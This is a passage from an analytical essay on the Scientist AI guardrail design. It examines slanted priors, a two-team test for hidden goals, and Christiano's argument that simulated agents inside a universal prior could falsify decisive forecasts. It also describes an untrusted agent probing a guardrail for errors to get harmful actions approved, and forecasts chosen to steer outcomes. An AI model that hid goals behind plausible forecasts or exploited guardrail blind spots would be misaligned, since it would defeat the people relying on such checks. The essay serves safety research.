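The most direct defense against a slanted conditional prior is to use more than one. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for the part that data can revise, combine it with every conditional prior the model allows for the rest, and report the resulting set of posteriors. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses such a set to choose the policy with the best worst-case result.

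For the new tool, the range runs from 0.2% to 30%. A guardrail that used the upper end would block the tool whether the builder preferred 90% or 99.9%. But if the builder had left out the 30% theory, the range would shrink to the single value 0.2%. The method protects against a slanted choice among the listed possibilities, but not against an incomplete list.

In economics, the range is sometimes narrow enough to be useful. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) found that the conditional prior had little influence on the estimated effects of a disruption to the oil supply, but notes other applications where that prior contributed much of the apparent information. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a prior only on what the data can identify and works out which answers remain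 possible. If none remain, the assumptions conflict with the data.

A Predictor that answers questions about everything would often produce a very wide range, and a guardrail that always used the upper end would block most new actions. Designers could narrow the range with further assumptions, but reviewers would then have to check those assumptions for the same slant.

Analysts can run a similar test on the data. Naveiro and colleagues point out that their method also works as an audit, since it can estimate how few deletions would reverse a decision. If deleting seven of 919 records would be enough, the decision is worth re-examining even when nobody suspects tampering. The audit uses only the records that remain, so it can show that a decision is fragile but not whether someone has already removed records.

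### Openness, commitment and independent builders

Publishing the prior and the code would help critics find a slant, but it would also help attackers, because the attacks on Bayesian inference were designed for an attacker with exactly this information. If the builders publish only after they have closed the dataset, critics can still inspect both, and outsiders can no longer use them to alter the data for that training run.

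Builders could also commit to a prior before they see the data, for example by depositing a copy with a third party. This would stop them from adjusting the prior until it gave the answer they wanted on known records. It would not stop the kind of steering in the table, which requires no knowledge of the records. Commitment would also be less effective for a system that learns from the public record, since its builders have already read much of it. It would work better for new trials, and for the rules that decide which sources enter the dataset. A builder who has to list the sources before reading them has less opportunity to drop the inconvenient ones.

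Several teams could each build a prior and compare their forecasts. If they disagreed about the new tool, that would show that the records are not enough to determine whether it is safe, which no one could tell from a single posterior. Repeating the training with a different random start, as Bengio and colleagues suggest for finding dangerous Predictors, would not reveal this because every run would have the same target.

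The teams would need different funders, data sources and vocabularies to count as independent. Zou and Liu found that the errors of two companies' language models were strongly correlated, which suggests that separate organizations are not enough. Someone would also have to choose a rule for combining the forecasts. If any team can block an action, one team with a sound prior can prevent harm, but a team with an ulterior motive can block every action. If a majority decides, a builder has to influence most of the teams.

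To address steering through description length, auditors could list the vocabulary's basic terms and library functions, replace each with its full definition, and see which forecasts change. A term whose definition mentions a particular date, company or product would be suspicious, because it shortens the description of an exception for that case. Ordinary categories are harder to audit. "Routine update" is a legitimate term, but whether it should cover the new tool depends on facts about the world that an audit of definitions cannot establish.

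Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for choices that the surrounding software makes at deployment, such as which of several self-consistent forecasts to release. They only assume that the prior and the dataset are purely epistemic inputs. Extending the audit to these inputs would at least make someone responsible for checking that assumption.

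## Whether the freedom in the prior can carry a hidden goal

A builder can slant the prior so that even a perfectly trained Predictor serves the builder's aim, but the argument for Scientist AI is mainly about the danger of a goal that nobody chose. To judge that danger, we have to distinguish a hidden goal, which means that something selects the answers for their effects on the world, from a posterior that is wrong and from errors that favor somebody's aims.

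### Telling an error from a goal

Suppose a sound analysis finds a 3% risk of harm if operators adopt a new tool, but the Predictor forecasts 0.5%. This forecast alone is evidence only of an error. If the Predictor also underestimates the risk of most other new tools, its errors are biased towards adoption, which benefits the companies that sell the tools. A hidden goal of getting tools adopted would produce a different pattern, in which the forecasts change whenever the way to get a tool adopted changes.

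Testers could look for a hidden goal by using two teams of operators. In each query, they would tell the Predictor which team will read the answer and ask how likely harm is if that team adopts a tool. The first team adopts the tool if the forecast is below 1%. The second distrusts the Predictor and adopts the tool only if the forecast is above 1%. The honest answer is the same for both teams, as long as they would use the tool in the same way.

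| What lies behind the forecasts | Forecast for the first team | Forecast for the second team | Errors on other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0.5% | 0.5% | too high about as often as too low |
| Bias towards adoption | 0.5% | 0.5% | usually too low |
| Goal of adoption | 0.5% | 5% | change direction with the team |

Suppose the testers toss a coin for each of 20 tools to decide which team reads the forecast. A forecaster that ignores which team is reading, whether or not it is accurate, has an even chance of favoring adoption each time, so it would favor adoption all 20 times in only about one in a million such tests. Bengio and colleagues similarly describe the statistical signature of intention as reliably producing an outcome that behavior not aimed at it would almost never produce.

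A Predictor that passed this test might still have a goal, because it could have detected the test, or its goal could concern one rare event that the 20 cases did not include. A failed test would show that something was selecting the answers, but not where the selection happened. In the earlier random-walk example, the Predictor only matched its posterior, yet a number stayed near 5 because the prior was certain of one pattern of published forecasts. Retraining from different random starts would help locate the cause. If only some of the trained networks fail, the cause is probably in those networks. If they all fail, the cause could be the posterior or a tendency that the training method gives every network.

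A goal can also operate without producing errors. Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if the forecast risk of failure is 2%, which makes the actual risk 2%. If the forecast is 60%, they withdraw their money, which makes the actual risk 60%. Either forecast would be accurate once released, so checking past accuracy cannot show why the system gave one instead of the other. In the 2026 design, the surrounding software makes this choice under audited rules. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if someone deleted the answer unread. That question has only one correct answer, but it describes a world in which nobody sees the forecast.

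### A designer's aim

The designer's route is the best established of the three because it follows from the factorization argument. A builder can assign any answers to unobserved questions without changing the probability of the records. This would usually produce a fixed bias, such as treating every new tool like an old one. But a builder could also write a prior that makes the answer depend on which team will read it. The Predictor would then fail the coin-toss test even though it was only approximating a posterior.

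The goal in that case would be the builder's. The tool would harm people just the same, but the remedy would be different. Replacing the prior could end the behavior, since retraining with the same prior would reproduce it. Unlike a live schemer, a prior of this kind adapts only to changes that the builder foresaw. If the operators invented a new, third rule for adopting tools once training was over, the forecasts would probably stop favoring adoption.

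### What accidents can produce

There is a fairly strong case that a prior nobody slanted on purpose produces only errors, not a hidden goal. The prior, the data and the hypothesis space determine $P_n$, and the calculation includes no utility function. A flat prior on climate sensitivity raises the estimated chance of extreme warming by the same amount whether a coastal planner or an oil company reads the result.

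Unrelated errors are also unlikely to add up to a plan, as in the earlier example of a harm that requires 10,000 separate misjudgments. But errors that come from the prior are often related. A prior that makes new tools too similar to old ones lowers the forecasts for all 20 tools in the test, so the chance that all the forecasts are too low is at least the chance that the prior has this fault. This would create an unintended bias towards adoption, but not a goal, because the second team would get the same low forecasts and reject the tools.

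Bengio and colleagues use a geometric version of the rarity argument for Predictors that stop short of the training minimum. Picture a Predictor's disagreement with $P_n$ as an arrow with one coordinate for each of $d$ queries, $m$ of which matter for a particular harm. In the simplest case, Predictors with similar loss have arrows of the same length, and every direction is equally likely. Let $v$ be the share of the arrow's squared length that lies in the $m$ harmful coordinates. Its average is $m/d$, and for any larger share $s$,

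$$\Pr(v \ge s) \le \exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(s\ln\frac{s}{m/d} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-m/d}\right)\right]$$

If 10,000 of a million queries matter, the average share is 1%. The probability that the share reaches 2% is at most about $10^{-850}$.

They warn that this rarity can disappear if the harmful deviations line up with the directions in which Predictors of similar loss vary most. This qualification is serious because a neural network computes all its answers with the same weights, so one change to them can move thousands of answers together. Suppose one in 200 networks at some level of loss treats "harm" as "reported harm", and this mistake is enough to make a network dangerous. Then at least one in 200 networks at that level is dangerous, however many queries there are.

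The bound also covers only departures from $P_n$. Bengio and colleagues write that sustained harm requires a coordinated pattern of deviations, even if the harm comes from a posterior that explains the data through a hidden strategic actor. This is correct if the network gives that explanation more weight than $P_n$ does. If $P_n$ itself gives it too much weight, a network that copies $P_n$ does not deviate. The assumption of guardrail adequacy has to cover that case, and it has the same weakness there as it does for a steered prior.

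Researchers could try to refute the rarity claim for a particular design by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss, as the 2026 paper proposes. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. The definition of "dangerous" refers to $P_n$, which nobody can compute for the real world, so such experiments would probably have to start in small artificial worlds where researchers can compute it.

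Training also brings in the implicit prior of neural networks, which Christiano calls "wrong" in *Better priors as a safety problem*. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* discusses the argument that a training method's tendencies, called *inductive biases*, decide which of several models with the same behavior we get, and that researchers do not understand these biases well. A goal could enter through this implicit prior. If the goal changed any answer in the permitted family, it would be a departure from $P_n$ and training would penalize it, but training that stopped early might not remove it.

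### Errors that look like goals

A reader of the 2025 paper objected in a forum discussion that even a system with no hidden goals could have the equivalent of persistent goals wherever its world model fails to match reality.

For example, suppose the posterior wrongly treats night work as much safer than day work. The guardrail blocks risky jobs during the day but permits them at night, so operators reschedule them. After a year, most of the dangerous work happens at night, as if the system had the goal of moving it there. The two-team test would distinguish this error from such a goal. If managers started moving jobs to the day whenever the night forecast was low, a system with that goal would raise its night forecasts, but a mistaken posterior would leave them unchanged.

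A fixed error is more dangerous when another system can exploit it to pursue a goal. Suppose an untrusted AI agent can propose 1,000 actions, each with a 5% risk of harm, and the guardrail mistakenly puts 0.5% of such actions below its 1% threshold. If these mistakes are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one action gets through. The agent can search for these mistakes even though the guardrail has no goal of its own. The 2026 paper leaves adversarial queries and the safety of systems that combine a Predictor with an agent to later work.

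The same reader questioned the line between agents and predictors, because a system that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once someone treats its outputs as moves. A member of the 2025 paper's team replied in a personal capacity that training is more likely to create a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes in the world, measures them over long periods and gives the system constant feedback from the world. On this view, an objective that scores only the system's outputs is at the safe end of the range. An ideal oracle answers according to a criterion such as truth, whatever people do in response, while a powerful agent changes its outputs to secure a result. The team member set aside self-fulfilling forecasts and accepted that training could still produce an agent by accident.

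This is a good answer to the chess objection and relies on the same distinction as the two-team test. It does not address mismatches between the world model and reality, since a truthful criterion applied to a wrong model still pushes events in a wrong direction. Another participant noted that training at the safe end may need more computing power to reach a given level of ability, which could bring back some of the risk.

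Accidental faults in the prior are almost certain to cause errors, and a shared fault could easily cause a bias. A hidden goal would need some process that tracks the effects of answers. An ordinary prior over tools or climate doesn't supply one, and whether training would create one in the network is an open empirical question.

### Agents inside a hypothesis

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano described how such a process could be part of the exact posterior. He argued that the universal prior may be malign because agents inside its programs could deliberately get a decisive forecast wrong. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) filled in the argument and added examples.

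The argument starts from the fact that some short programs simulate whole universes. John Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells with a rule that takes a sentence or two to state, yet it can carry out any computation. If a simulated universe is large enough and runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve under its laws without the program having to specify them.

These beings might then realize that people in other universes use a universal prior to make decisions, and that their own universe is one of the programs in it. A program affects the forecasts only through what it prints, so it needs a rule for where in the simulated universe to read its output. The beings can work out which places a short rule would pick and write messages there.

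At first, they would write accurate predictions of data that people elsewhere are likely to care about. Their program would then fit the data as well as the true theory, so the odds between the two would not change. When a decisive question came up, they would write whatever answer served their aims. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of such a question, in which a predictor is asked what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, so that the people asking can use the result in advance. A false prediction could cause harm long before anyone could check it.

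Whether the beings would have enough influence depends on how long their program is compared with the true theory. The figures below are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

| Part of the description | True theory | Theory with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Where to read the data | 300 bits | 60 bits |
| Which data the agents chose to copy | none | 100 bits |
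| Total | 700 bits | 560 bits |

The true theory needs many bits to pick out one sensor from all the places and times in our universe. The agents can write in the easiest place for a program to read, and they copy only data that important decisions depend on. Relatively few sources provide such data, so specifying our sensor among them takes fewer bits. In this example, the theory with agents is 140 bits shorter, which makes it about $10^{42}$ times as probable as the true theory.

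The posterior would then be almost entirely malign but still the unique optimum of training. A Predictor that matched it exactly would give answers that the agents in one of its hypotheses had selected for their effects. Uniqueness leaves the network no freedom over its answers, but the agents' choices would already be part of the target it is trained to match. These agents could also reason about arrangements that no designer foresaw and respond to them, which a prior slanted by a designer could not do.

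### Disputes about the argument

One reply relies on the guarantees for Solomonoff's method. Total excess loss is at most $\ln(1/w)$, so agents who keep lying must lose their influence. But a forecast that gives a probability of one in a million to what then happens adds only about 20 bits of loss. Agents with a lead of 140 bits could tell seven such lies before the true theory drew level, and one might be enough to achieve their goal. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points to a similar guarantee for predictors that consider only programs with a limited running time, but it also leaves room for a few such lies.

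Cole Wyeth, who wrote the essay (2025), had earlier rejected the argument for another reason. He thought the universal prior works properly, so if it assigns significant probability to being inside a simulation, so should we. On this view, the supposed attack is just a correct inference. Wyeth has since partly changed his mind. His earlier reply would be convincing if we had good reason to accept the prior's odds. But the 140-bit lead in the table comes from a convention about program length, and a language that could specify our sensor in 150 fewer bits would put the true theory ahead.

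Another commenter on the essay suggested that the problem may be more about decisions than beliefs. A person who thought simulators might be producing the evidence could still refuse to do what the simulators wanted. Designers could build such a policy into a guardrail only if they knew which forecasts to distrust.

Later writers have also disagreed about how much the argument matters. The list *Malign prior arguments* includes a 2022 essay by Charlie Steiner, who accepts in the title that the prior is malign but adds "It's not a big deal", and a 2024 essay by David Matolcsi, who calls the argument a special case of a simpler one.

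How much of the posterior the agents' theory needs depends on what the agents want. Suppose the other hypotheses together give an action a 10% risk of harm, and the agents' theory gives it none. The agents' theory then needs more than 90% of the posterior to bring the average below a guardrail's 1% threshold. But if the agents want to block a harmless action, their theory can predict harm with certainty, and 1% of the posterior is enough. It is therefore much harder to get a dangerous action past a guardrail that averages over hypotheses than to get a safe one blocked. Blocking a safe action can also be harmful, for example if the action is an urgent repair.

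### Ten extra bits

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply to Christiano that the prior will favor honest theories. Building an agent with goals into a theory takes extra bits, and ten bits of "agentic instructions" make the theory 1,024 times less probable. They expect elaborate agency to take many more. They also argue that these additions would tend to make the theory's predictions worse, which would lower its posterior probability further. They say the threat needs more research.

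If the agent is an addition to an otherwise honest theory, the first penalty is very effective. A theory with about a thousandth of the posterior can change any forecast by at most about 0.1 percentage points, so it could affect a guardrail's decision only if the forecast was already very close to the threshold. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit additions, and if all of them produced agents, the agents together would have as much prior weight as the honest theory. But they would push a forecast in the same direction only to the extent that they shared an aim.

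Christiano's agents, however, arise from the laws of a simulated universe, just as people arise from the laws of physics without a separate clause that mentions them. We therefore have to compare two different programs, as in the table, and either could be shorter. The ten-bit argument shows that a designer's or programmer's explicit "pursue this goal" clause would carry a large penalty in the prior, but not that every short theory is free of agents.

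The second penalty depends on how often the agentic theory's predictions differ from the honest theory's. If they differ only at a decisive moment that has not yet come, the agentic theory has lost no likelihood. Even if the agent acts sooner, its theory may lose very little. Suppose the theory mispredicts one record in a million and loses 20 bits each time. It would take about 500,000 records for the expected loss to equal the ten extra bits.

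Bengio and colleagues argue more convincingly that a network with limited computing power would predict less accurately if it used some of that power to plan a takeover. This argument applies to the trained network and not to the exact posterior, but people would use the network. The argument is weaker against a goal that needs little planning during each forecast, such as following a simple rule to understate one kind of risk.

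A limit on computing power also affects Christiano's argument. It would rule out both theories in the table, because each simulates a universe in full and no real machine could run either. Only rough theories would remain, and it is unclear whether they could contain capable agents. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, raises a related doubt, which is that agents inside a program must understand the predictor well enough to control it while using less computing power than the predictor does.

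According to one reply to nostalgebraist, the agents do need a more efficient method of prediction than the predictor has, but such differences are common because algorithms for the same task vary enormously in speed. For example, a slow search through many small programs might find one that learns faster than the search does. If the faster learner also had aims, its agency would not reduce its accuracy, since the search would have selected it for predicting well. This answers the claim that such a difference is impossible, but it does not show that a learner found this way would have aims, or that it would know which forecasts to falsify.

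### Agents and causal models

Scientist AI's hypotheses are causal models, not programs that print a stream of data, but this difference does not exclude Christiano's agents. A causal model is also a program, and the 2026 paper's definition does not restrict how that program arrives at its rules. In principle, the program could simulate a universe whose inhabitants choose the rules.

Some features of the design would make this harder. Future variables must share their mechanisms with past ones, so the inhabitants could not write a new rule for the decisive moment. They would need the loophole described earlier, an input that never varied in the data. The true theory might also need far fewer than 300 bits to locate its data. People gather records because they consider them important, and a theory that describes those people can pick out the dataset by its importance, as the agents do.

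Bengio and colleagues expect that malicious agents in the posterior would raise the forecasts of harm and that explanations would reveal them. Both safeguards would work less well against Christiano's agents. The forecasts would rise for an agent that acts inside the modeled world, but Christiano's agents act by choosing what the theory predicts, so if they choose "no harm", the theory's forecast of harm is low. Asking for an explanation might not reveal them either, because the Explainer proposes statements about the modeled world, and the agents would be part of the computation behind the model.

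The question remains open for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power and a simplicity prior, because the answer depends on program lengths that nobody can calculate. For a Predictor that someone could build, this route is much more speculative than a designer's slant or a shared accidental error. It requires agents that fit within the computing budget, recognize the Predictor's situation, and have enough posterior weight when the decisive question comes up. Researchers could study parts of this on a small scale by computing exact posteriors over short programs and checking whether any of the most probable programs contain learners.
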